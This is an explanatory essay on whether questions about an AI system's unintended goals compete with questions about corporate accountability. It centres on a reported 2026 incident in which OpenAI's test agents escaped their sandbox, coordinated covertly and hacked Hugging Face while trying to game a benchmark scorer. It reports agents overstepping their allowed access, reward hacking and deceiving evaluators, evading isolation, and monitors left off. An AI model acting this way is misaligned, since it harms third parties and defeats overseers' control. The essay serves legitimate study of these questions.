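# Do questions about an AI system's goals compete with questions about who is accountable for its harm?

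## Two questions about one incident, and four ways they could compete

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. It may run code, browse the web or operate other software. When an agent does damage, some people ask whether it was pursuing a goal nobody wanted, and others ask which company is accountable. Safety researchers, lawyers and critics of the AI industry disagree about whether one question gets in the way of the other, and since July 2026 they have argued about the same incident.

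### The incident

In that month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face was the first to make the intrusion public, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company reported that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from end to end. The company had logged more than 17,000 events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no tampering with the models its users download. It had told law enforcement, and it did not know which AI model the agents ran on.

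Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and had made them less likely to refuse such work for this purpose. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and tried to get the test solutions. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal.

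On August 5, OpenAI told a security conference that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board. On August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published its own post-mortem, and outside reviewers from the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis. The reviewers' analysis is the best source for the scale of the incident. In it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, all of which OpenAI had meant to keep apart from one another. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

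IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including about two and a half days of activity inside the company's systems. The known damage was small by comparison. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

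*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the August post-mortem, dates the agents' first message of this kind to 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the problems it knew about and restarted the evaluations, but the leaders who handled the repair did not know what the earlier team had seen. An alarm on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had published its notice.

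### What people asked about it

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) sorts the early public answers to "How did this happen?" into three groups. Enthusiasts said it happened because OpenAI's models are so good. People worried about human extinction gave the same answer and added that this is bad. A third group, many of them security professionals, said it happened because OpenAI was bad at its job. The first two groups attributed the incident to the models and the third to the company, so "How did this happen?" covered two different questions.

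The causal-agency question is whether an AI system's own goal-directed behaviour produced a harm, and whether its makers intended that goal. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably works towards, regardless of what happens inside the system. A goal is unintended if the developer or user did not want the system to pursue it.

The August documents contain detailed evidence on this question. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they went on because they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to aim mainly at learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer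 made no such check, so hundreds of agents had broken into another company's servers without improving their scores. It is hard to see how anyone at OpenAI could have intended that.

One reason for caution is that the account of what the agents were after has already shifted once. In July OpenAI described a theft of test solutions, and in August it still named the search for solutions online as a primary driver, which is not quite the emphasis of the outside reviewers. Another is that the agents' goal was limited to the task at hand. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as summarised by The Indian Express, pointed out that the agents were still trying to complete tasks that people had given them, and that there is little evidence so far of persistent goals of their own. The agents were meant to solve the exercise, but along the way they adopted the unintended goal of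 deceiving the scorer by way of Hugging Face.

The accountability question is which people or organisations must explain, justify and make good a harm. Answering it requires other facts, several of which OpenAI published itself. The company had not given these evaluations the protections it uses for its public products. In later tests, running the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

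On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over such failures. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made an extensive effort "to understand and address misaligned model activity". Much of this reply was about models, whereas Bonta had complained about management. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to Bonta's subject that month when he called the incident a complete mistake, though he rejected California's description of it. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

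### Misalignment, misuse and the word "responsible"

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system's behaviour aims at and what its developers or users intended. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July allowed for misuse, because one possibility it listed was a "jailbroken" model, meaning one whose restrictions somebody has bypassed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed who was running the agents and why, and the likely diagnosis changed from misuse to misalignment, although the server logs had not changed.

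Misalignment and misuse do not cover every case. A company can handle a misaligned system carelessly, which is not misuse in the sense given here because nobody intends the harm. California's complaint, for example, alleges inadequate testing and security, and the state can allege this without denying that the agents were misaligned.

"Responsible" causes more trouble, because people change its meaning without saying so. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, two AI models "were responsible for the cyberattack", and a paragraph later Hugging Face learns that "OpenAI was responsible". Readers are unlikely to be confused, but the two statements make different kinds of claim. People use the word in at least four senses.

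Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about, as a storm is responsible for a fallen tree. The agents were causally responsible for the break-in, and so were two flaws that Hugging Face's investigators found in its own software, though few would conclude that Hugging Face is to blame. Moral responsibility is narrower. A person who bears it deserves blame or credit, and philosophers usually require that the person knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have acted differently.

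Legal responsibility exists where the law attaches a consequence, such as damages or a penalty, and it does not always follow blame. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said that some people want AI companies to pay whenever an agent they deploy breaks out and does damage, while others want a court to ask first whether the company was careless. An advocacy group that sued in September argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Read as a legal claim, that could in principle be true even if no employee had done anything wrong.

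The last sense, answerability, means owing someone an account of one's actions, which they may question and reject. A company can stop being answerable to one party and remain answerable to another. Hugging Face's chief executive said in the summer that his company would not take legal action at that time, but his decision did not release OpenAI from answering to an attorney general or to the public. The accountability question mainly concerns legal responsibility and answerability, and moral blame often prompts people to ask it. The causal sense belongs with the causal-agency question. An AI system can therefore be responsible in the causal sense while a company is responsible in all the others.

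### Where the dispute came from

The disagreement is older than AI agents. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, described two ways that builders with good intentions could still fail. They might give a system the wrong aim, or they might choose the right aim and get a system that did something else. One of his examples was a story, probably a legend, about army researchers who trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks and ended up with one that could tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more explicit about priorities in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the sponsor of an AI project must make sure that the developers serve the sponsor's interests, and that the project must make sure that the system serves the project's. He thought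 the first problem was familiar and that ordinary management could deal with it, but that the second, which he called the control problem, needed methods that did not yet exist. Neither writer denied that people might misuse AI. They gave priority to control because who has a very capable system matters much less if nobody can steer it.

Critics objected that describing a danger as one no person caused is convenient for the people who build the machine. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products and so helps to advertise them. Klonick applied it to the open letters about extinction that the heads of AI companies signed while competing to build the systems they warned about. She also argued that legislators who picture an overpowering machine will turn to a kill switch, when what failed in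 July was a company's containment, which audits, incident reports and liability rules would address. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, had told reporters that people decided to switch the safeguards off, and that talk of an agent acting on its own draws some of the criticism away from the company. Part of the disagreement, though not all of it, arises because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about systems far more capable than any that existed, while the critics are writing about firms that exist now.

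### Four ways of competing

The claim that the two questions "compete" can mean at least four things, which a car accident can help distinguish. A garage services a car, the brakes fail a week later, and the car injures a cyclist. One question is what made the brakes fail, and the other is whether the garage is accountable for the injury.

#### Logical conflict

Two questions compete in this way if an answer to one contradicts an answer to the other. An engineer who traces the failure to a worn seal does not contradict a lawyer who holds the garage accountable for skipping an inspection, and the lawyer will probably call the engineer as a witness. A contradiction requires a stronger statement, such as that nothing the garage could have done would have prevented the failure. If that is true, and if nobody has a duty to do the impossible, then the garage had no duty to prevent the failure.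 But this statement is about what the garage could have done as well as about the seal. When an explanation of a breakdown seems to contradict a charge of negligence, it is worth checking whether the explanation includes a claim about what someone could have done.

#### Evidential dependence

Here the answer to one question is evidence that changes the answer to the other, without contradicting it. The garage looks less negligent if the engineer finds a casting flaw that no inspection could have revealed, and more negligent if the engineer finds brake pads worn down to the backing plate. "Competing" is a slightly misleading word for this, since the engineer's findings can strengthen the case against the garage as easily as weaken it.

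There are findings of this kind from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI discovered that elaborate cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to its unreleased model. This fact about a system's behaviour bears on what the staff might have expected. It is less clear how much it proves, because OpenAI found the pattern only when it reviewed the records with better monitoring, and someone still has to decide whether the company should have looked sooner.

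#### Blame displacement

In this case, blaming the system reduces the blame placed on people. Suppose the cyclist's neighbours have all read the same accident report, but some are told that "the brakes failed" and others that "the garage sent the car out with worn brakes". If the first group blames the garage less, the wording has shifted the blame, because both groups know the same facts about the garage.

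This differs from evidential dependence because it involves no new information. A neighbour who forgives the garage after hearing of a hidden casting flaw has drawn a reasonable conclusion from a relevant fact, while one who forgives it because "brakes" was the subject of the sentence has learned nothing relevant. In a real dispute the two are hard to tell apart, because a company that describes its system's behaviour usually supplies new facts and a new emphasis together.

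#### Crowding out

Attention, money or inquiry spent on one question may be lost to the other. Suppose the accident investigator has forty hours for the case and spends them all in the laboratory examining the broken seal. By the time anyone thinks to visit the garage, the service records are gone. The evidence against the garage is lost, even though the investigator has said nothing false and may not have changed anyone's opinion of it.

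The search for a culprit can also obstruct the search for a cause. If the garage's lawyers fear a lawsuit and forbid the mechanics to talk, nobody may learn why the seal wore out, and other cars with the same seal stay on the road. One inquiry can crowd out the other only if both need the same scarce resource. Wijk and colleagues had six days in total on OpenAI's premises, and their scope excluded the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. That narrow scope would count as crowding out only if their work replaced an inquiry into those matters, and a narrow report alone does not show that it did.

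#### A "no" on one leaves the others open

Each of the four needs its own kind of evidence. Logical conflict can be tested by working out what the statements mean. Evidential dependence depends on what courts and investigators may reasonably infer from a finding. Testing whether blame moves requires experiments on people, and testing for crowding out requires a count of hours, budgets and inquiries. A proof that "the seal was worn" and "the garage was negligent" are compatible therefore does not show whether a jury will blame the garage less after hearing about the seal. If an experiment found that the jury blamed the garage exactly as much as before, that would not show that anyone had obtained the service records.

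Much of the argument over Hugging Face misses this point. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* held that AI companies are responsible for their models' behaviour, that they do not fully control their most advanced models, and that one can easily believe both. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warned that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. Both could be correct, because the column is about whether two beliefs are consistent and the paper is about how an investigation goes wrong in practice.

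## The reply that one question describes and the other judges

Platformer remarks that one can easily hold both beliefs about AI companies. This relies on a distinction that lawyers and philosophers made long before AI agents existed, between finding out how a harm came about and deciding who must answer for it. If the distinction holds, people who study a system's goals do not contradict people who want to hold its maker to account.

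### The argument

The reply has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Evidence about a system's behaviour and mechanism, and about what its makers wanted, settles the causal-agency question.
2. Nobody can settle the accountability question without a norm, meaning a rule about what people or organisations owe to others.
3. No statement of the first kind, taken alone, entails or contradicts a statement of the second kind.
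4. An answer to the causal-agency question therefore cannot contradict an answer to the accountability question.

The first premise fits the way investigators work. An investigator who doubts that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to deceive a scorer can read more of their messages, or run the agents again after telling them that the scorer checks only the final answer. If the agents then leave other companies' servers alone, the claim that they were trying to deceive the scorer becomes more likely. The investigator doesn't have to decide what OpenAI owed to Hugging Face to do any of this.

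Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, discusses an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg that illustrates the second premise. A dog can kill a person, perhaps even deliberately, but it cannot commit murder, because murder violates a norm that does not bind dogs. A film of a killing would show who died and how, but a viewer with no rule against murder to apply could not tell from it that the killing was a murder. Likewise, OpenAI's records can show that its monitors were not running, but the claim that OpenAI should have had them running depends on a rule about the care a company owes to outsiders.

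Deciding who is accountable takes a great deal of description, such as who left the monitors off and what those people knew, so the usual slogan that one question describes and the other judges is a little too neat. But description alone is never enough to settle accountability, as it can be for the question about goals.

The third premise is a version of the rule, usually credited to David Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Suppose someone argues that the agents pursued a goal nobody intended, so OpenAI is not accountable. That argument needs another premise, such as "companies are not accountable for goals they did not intend". This premise is a norm, and not obviously a good one, since the owner of a dangerous dog may have to pay for a bite the owner never wanted. The opposite inference, from an unintended goal to an accountable company, also needs a norm. Two people who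 agree on everything the agents did can still disagree about which norm is right.

Even a much stronger fact can leave open who should be held accountable. If nobody at a company could have prevented the harm, most people would drop the moral blame, but a legal duty to pay might remain. *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, a set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives the example of parents who are legally responsible for damage their young children cause, even though the parents could not have prevented it. The law may hold the parents responsible because someone has to compensate the victim.

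### Four cases

Two statements are logically independent if each can be true or false whether or not the other is true. "The system pursued an unintended goal" and "the developer is answerable" can be true or false in four combinations. If the statements conflicted, at least one combination would be impossible, but we can describe a case of each without contradiction.

| | Developer answerable | Developer not answerable |
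|---|---|---|
| **Unintended goal** | Test agents break into another company's servers to deceive a scorer, and their developer had left its monitors off | A courier firm removes a developer's safeguard, and the agent learns to report parcels as delivered while they are still in the van |
| **No unintended goal** | Driver-assistance software fails to recognise a parked fire truck, and its maker had concealed that weakness | A translation program accurately translates a threatening letter for the person who wrote it |

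The break-in is the Hugging Face incident. A company that runs such a test owes an explanation to the company its agents attacked, whatever a court decides about penalties.

In an invented example, a courier firm buys a delivery agent whose developer has built in a check that requires a photograph of each parcel on the doorstep. The developer has warned customers in writing not to remove the check. The firm removes it to save time and rewards the agent for every parcel marked "delivered". The agent learns to mark parcels early, and a patient goes without medicine. Nobody at either company wanted the agent to do this, so its goal is unintended. It is reasonable to hold the courier firm answerable, but not the developer. "Not answerable" in the table therefore refers only to the developer, and another organisation may still have to make good the harm.

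The third case starts from a real crash, recounted in *Is My Car Evil?* (2019). On 22 January 2018, a car travelling at 100 km/h on Interstate 405 in California hit the back of a parked fire truck. The brakes worked and nothing blocked the driver's view, but the driver did not brake. Suppose, whatever the crash investigators found, that software was in control of the car and mistook the stationary truck for background. The software was then working towards the outcome its maker wanted, a car that keeps to its lane at a steady speed, but was bad at it. If the maker knew about this weakness and hid it from drivers, the maker is accountable even though the software had no unintended goal.

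In the case of the letter, the program did what its user asked and did it well. The user caused the harm deliberately, and few people would ask the program's developer to apologise to the recipient.

The break-in shows that a developer can be to blame even when its system had an unintended goal, and the parcels show that such a developer can also be blameless. When there was no unintended goal, a company can still be to blame, as the fire truck shows, or blameless, as the letter shows.

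A reader may dispute the verdicts. Someone who thinks that the makers of AI products should pay for all the harm connected with them will move the parcels and the letter into the left-hand column. But that reader has changed the norm, not the facts, because the agent still marked the same parcels as delivered. The argument succeeds as long as the original verdicts are free of contradiction, even if they are incorrect.

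### Independent does not mean irrelevant

The table shows only that all four combinations are possible, not how often each occurs or what an investigator should conclude on learning that a goal was unintended.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators have closed their files on 100 incidents, half of which involved an unintended goal. They found the developer answerable in 40 of those 50 incidents and in 10 of the other 50. All four combinations occur, so whether the system had an unintended goal and whether the developer is answerable are logically independent. Yet the chance that the developer is answerable for a randomly chosen incident is 50 per cent before anyone looks at the system's goal, and 80 per cent once an unintended goal is discovered. If the 40 and the 10 changed places, the same discovery would lower the chance to 20 per cent.

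The argument that one question describes and the other judges shows that their answers cannot contradict each other. It leaves open whether the answer to one is evidence about the other, since logic permits either. A lawyer who calls the agents' goals "a separate question" may mean that they do not settle the case, which is true, or that the court need not hear about them, which the argument does not support.

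### Hart and Honoré's two kinds of inquiry

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and A.M. Honoré drew a similar distinction in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959). They called an inquiry explanatory when people ask for a cause because they do not understand why something happened. After a plane crash, for example, investigators may not know whether lightning struck the aircraft or a part failed. An inquiry is attributive when everybody knows the sequence of events and wants to know whose doing it was. Investigators may know that a mechanic neglected a fault and that the pilot did not use a procedure that would have corrected it, and ask whether to attribute the crash to the pilot or the mechanic. Honoré later described these as two functions of the idea of a cause in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled "Causation in the Law". The first is to pick out the conditions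 that best account for an event, and the second is to determine how far an agent's responsibility for outcomes extends.

The causal-agency and accountability questions do not match Hart and Honoré's first and second kinds of inquiry well, because both kinds end in a statement about causes. In *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (1986), the philosopher W.H. Dray went further and doubted that there are two kinds of causal inquiry.

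Dray's main argument uses the same plane. Hart and Honoré had said that people pick out the cause of an event from its many conditions by two tests, looking for something abnormal and for a voluntary human action. Suppose an explanatory inquiry stops at the mechanic's negligence, and a later attributive inquiry ends by blaming the pilot for an omission. On Hart and Honoré's account both inquiries used the same tests, so Dray concluded that at least one must be mistaken. If the pilot's omission is causal enough to end a search for who is responsible, it is also enough to end a search for an explanation.

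Dray then looked for another way to separate the two inquiries and found none that worked. Value judgements enter both, and people use the phrase "was responsible for" of natural events too. The most promising proposal was that attributive inquiries concern consequences and explanatory ones concern causes, but it did not fit all of Hart and Honoré's examples. In one example that did fit, a contractor failed to take precautions against flooding, so a neighbour's land stayed under water longer than it should have. The extra damage was a consequence of the contractor's negligence, although "forces of nature" were its cause. In another example, however, a neighbour looking after a house forgot to lock the door and a thief took the silver, and Hart and Honoré were content to say that the neighbour's omission caused the loss. Dray concluded that "there is no such thing as attributive causal judgment",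 only ordinary causal inquiry, which people sometimes undertake because they intend to raise the question of responsibility afterwards.

This damages any defence of the reply that appeals to two sorts of causation. It does much less damage to the numbered argument, which relies only on the distinction between causing a harm and having to answer for it. Dray kept that distinction. He reported Hart and Honoré's view that saying a person caused a result gives a reason, though not a sufficient one, to hold that person responsible. He also agreed that an inquirer can reach a causal conclusion without first deciding who was responsible.

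Hart and Honoré took their example of the gap from a New York case of 1866. A man in the city carelessly starts a fire in his own house, and it spreads next door and then along the row. Under New York law he was liable only for the first neighbouring house, though by any ordinary standard he caused the rest of the damage too. If the row had stood somewhere without this rule, the fire would have burned in the same way and he would have owed much more.

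People can also be liable for harm they did not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's examples include employers whose employees do wrong in the course of their work. These people are liable because they bear the risk. The entry adds that in modern law an animal, a fire or a machine can cause harm, but only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible for it. A finding that an AI agent caused a break-in therefore cannot make the agent the defendant in place of the company.

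The first premise is somewhat less secure in court than in a laboratory. Broadbent (2009) argued in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* that what counts as a cause in fact is partly a legal question. The causal-agency question avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns only whether a system's goal-directed behaviour was among the causes of a harm, not whether it should be called *the* cause.

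### A source of harm that nobody can blame

In Hart and Honoré's examples, the things that cause harm without being responsible for it are mostly simple, such as storms and faulty parts. An AI agent looks more like a person because it adapts to obstacles and keeps going. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that such a machine could be the source of a good or evil action without being responsible for it.

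Floridi and Sanders start from a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer decides to look at. If the only feature is the power to bring about changes, a human being and an earthquake both count as agents. That is too broad, so they add three conditions. An agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Human beings and some computer programs meet all three conditions, but an earthquake does not. On their definition, such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states.

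They compared such programs with search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a buried person is the source of something good, and its handlers praise it, but the dog is playing a game and nobody thinks it is morally responsible for the rescue. By the same reasoning, engineers can identify a program as the source of a harm and rebuild it without blaming it.

This supports the reply, but the terms are easy to misread. Floridi and Sanders said that artificial agents can be "accountable", by which they meant only that an agent is the source of a morally significant action. They kept "responsible" for agents that deserve praise or blame. Their sense of "accountable" has little to do with the accountability question. Quoting them in a dispute over OpenAI as having shown that AI agents are accountable would badly mislead the audience.

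The term "moral agent" causes similar trouble. Brey (2014) says it traditionally refers to beings that can be held morally responsible for their actions. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* likewise treats the link between moral agency and accountability as part of the concept, and as comparatively uncontroversial. Floridi and Sanders were free to define the term differently, but a reader who knows only its ordinary meaning will take the statement that a program is a moral agent to mean that the program can be blamed, which they denied.

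Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, replied on behalf of the people who build such programs. They argued that a program that cannot modify its table of rules is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. For a program that can rewrite its whole table, can learn, and meets the conditions that Floridi and Sanders set, they held that the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility". So the designer stays responsible whether or not the program is a moral agent, as we would expect from the table of four cases. The small step down from "full" to "strong" suggests that Grodzinsky and colleagues thought a program's ability to learn might make some difference to the designer's share, which is compatible with the two questions being logically independent.

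### Agency without a transfer of responsibility

The closest ancestor of the present reply is a paper by 22 researchers who addressed specialists in the fairness and accountability of algorithms, many of whom distrust talk of machine agency. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, did not define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They named four characteristics that come in degrees, and held that a system is more agentic the more it has of them, particularly in combination:

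- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that people give it without being told concretely how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or to make predictions over a long period.

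Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, and the person no longer chooses which papers are relevant. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they do only what their makers set them to do, in a confined space. Chan and colleagues called such robots autonomous but said they lack agency. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably rank high on all four characteristics, since they found their own route to another company's servers and pursued it for days without anyone's approval.

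Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They cited a 2017 article in which Johnson and Verdicchio claimed that the people who design a computational artefact control how it behaves. They thought such statements accurate for many purposes but misleading about machine learning, where a system's responses can lead to outcomes nobody foresaw. They also distinguished agency from bugs, which other writers had already recognised as a limit on human control.

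In the same paper they insisted that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". They drew a comparison with employment, where an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, although the employee is plainly an agent. The comparison shows that one party's agency is consistent with another party's liability, but it is less helpful for deciding who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. A victim can often sue the employee as well as the employer, whereas nobody can sue an AI agent. Negligent hiring also requires proof that the employer chose carelessly, so it is a narrower basis for liability than the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs at work.

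Chan and colleagues knew that other writers had called AI agency a myth that hides human decisions and the poor treatment of human workers. They shared those concerns but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who think a machine cannot have agency will not notice when they are handing their own agency over to one.

### What a disclaimer cannot do

A critic can accept all of this and still object that people may repeat a claim without its disclaimer. Chan and colleagues deny in one sentence of their abstract that recognising agency shifts human responsibility, and in the next they describe machine learning systems as "not fully under human control". A company's lawyer could quote the second sentence and leave out the first. Attention can also shift away from a company without selective quotation. When OpenAI's spokesperson answered a complaint about management with a remark about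 "misaligned model activity", the remark did not contradict the complaint, but it may still have moved the conversation from the company to the model.

This concern is harder for Chan and colleagues to dismiss because they chose the word "agency" expecting it to change what readers believe about developers' control. If the word can do that, it can also change what readers believe about developers' responsibility, and a one-sentence denial may not prevent that.

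The objection relies on the third premise. Critics complain when a listener hears that an agent acted on its own and concludes that the company is not accountable, because that conclusion does not follow. If an unintended goal did entail that the company was not accountable, the listener would be right. The first two premises also survive, since they concern how to settle each question, not how audiences react to the answers.

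Defenders of the reply often wrongly assume, without saying so, that if the answers cannot contradict each other, asking one question cannot get in the way of the other. Chan and colleagues came close to making this mistake. They raised the worry that describing systems as agents distracts from human responsibility, and replied that the demand for accountable companies "is not in contention with" the idea that systems can be agentic. But two ideas can be consistent even if one draws attention away from the other, so this reply does not address the worry. Their better answer was that seeing systems as agents can draw attention to harms and to a shared duty to prevent them. This does address the worry, but it is a prediction about how people respond to a description, and it could turn out to be wrong.

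## Value judgements inside the descriptive question

The argument that the two questions cannot conflict assumes that facts alone can settle whether a system pursued an unintended goal. A critic can reply that someone who calls a goal "unintended", names an AI system as the cause of a harm or says that it "went rogue" may already be judging how things ought to have gone. If so, an answer to the descriptive question depends partly on a value judgement, and it might contradict an answer about accountability.

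### Unintended by whom?

A goal is unintended only in relation to someone's intentions. OpenAI's August summary describes a well-known boat-racing game in which a program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly because that earned it points. Its engineers had wanted the boat to finish races.

The Hugging Face incident involved a victim as well as a model trying to get the answer to a task from a place that was off limits. While investigating the break-in, OpenAI found another case of this behaviour. An agent asked to recreate a software package had used an unknown weakness in its testing interface to reach the original, copied it into its answer and collected a high reward. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced this sort of cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to try it in the July tests, where it led the model to Hugging Face's servers.

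The training objective, the rule that determines which behaviour earns a reward, rewarded this behaviour. A rule has no intentions, so "the training objective intended it" can only mean that the rule rewarded it. The engineers wanted a package that the agent had built itself, so they did not intend the copying, let alone the break-in. Hugging Face did not want intruders on its servers, and would not have wanted them even if every engineer at OpenAI had. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish literally, which makes sense only if we distinguish the wording of the wish from what the wisher meant.

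The definition of an unintended goal refers to the developer or the user but not the victim. If OpenAI had wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face, the damage would have been the same, but the agents would have had no unintended goal and the case would count as misuse. The definition suits people who want to know whether developers can get a system to do what they want. Someone who cares more about protecting outsiders could reasonably define the term differently.

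Developers and users can also want different things. If a user persuades a chatbot to plan a fraud, the user intended the plan and the developer tried to prevent it. An investigator who reports an "unintended goal" therefore has to specify whose intentions the goal went against.

A company is also not a single mind. In a July post, the computer scientist Cal Newport cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and that its staff were "unsurprised" when one came. But expecting an outcome is different from wanting it, just as a driver with worn tyres may expect to skid one day without wanting to. The warning doesn't mean the break-in was intended, though it is important evidence about whether OpenAI was careful.

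A question can require a reference person without being evaluative. Whether a lamp is to the left of a sofa depends on where the observer stands, but that is not a value judgement. Once an investigator specifies "the engineers who ran the test", what those engineers wanted is a fact about them. Their instructions, messages and reaction when they found out what happened are evidence of it.

A model's own output can also be evidence. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AI systems that cheated on tests even though they were aware that users did not intend this. One of the July agents wrote in its reasoning that its instructions were to exploit the target, "not external HF". Such text is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does, but here it only has to show that a reader of the task could tell what was outside its scope.

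### What people pick out as the cause

Causal selection means picking one of the many conditions of an outcome as "the cause". In *Causation Outside the Law*, Lipton (1992) discusses a house fire that would not have happened without both an arsonist's match and oxygen. People call the arson a cause and the oxygen a mere condition. Lipton thought that Hart and Honoré had relied too heavily on abnormality to explain such choices, since many causes are normal. Pneumonia, for example, is a common cause of death among elderly people.

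Lipton instead proposed two conditions, one of which is that a cause must significantly raise the likelihood of its effect. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows down and later collides with a lorry at a crossroads. If he had never sped, he would have reached the crossroads at a different moment and missed the lorry. But the speeding did not make a collision there more likely, so people do not call it a cause.

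The other condition is that a cause must mark a difference between the case where the effect happened and a contrasting case where it did not. Lipton took an example from Hart and Honoré, in which an Indian peasant says that drought caused a famine and an international food authority says that the government caused it by failing to store grain. Both can be right, because the drought explains why there was a famine this year and not last year, while the lack of stored grain explains why India had a famine and a country with reserves did not.

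What counts as the cause of the Hugging Face incident also depends on the comparison being made. If someone asks why the agents broke into other companies' systems in this test when they would rarely do so with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the answer is the missing safeguards. Wijk and colleagues estimated that agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. If someone asks why the unreleased model's agents were so much more active, the answer is likely to be something about that model, unless OpenAI simply ran many more copies of it. A critic of OpenAI and a misalignment researcher can therefore name different causes and both be correct.

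So far, the choice of a cause has depended on the inquirer's interests, which need not be moral. Another of Lipton's examples comes closer to morals. A woman leaves a small fire unattended, and an unexpected hurricane spreads it through a forest. People would not normally say that leaving the fire caused the destruction, but they would if she had known from the forecast that the hurricane was coming. Only her knowledge differs between the two versions. Similarly, people who believe that OpenAI had a warning will be more willing to call its decision to run the tests a cause of the break-in.

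Experiments show more directly that norms affect causal selection. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) describe a philosophy department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors must buy their own. Both groups take them anyway, despite the receptionist's reminders. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

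The receptionist is left without a pen if both the assistant and Professor Smith take one, but not if only one of them does, so the two acts play the same role in causing the problem. Participants in an experiment that Knobe and Fraser published in 2008 nevertheless rated them differently. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for the same statement about the assistant. Each participant rated only one of the statements, so nobody had to choose between the two people.

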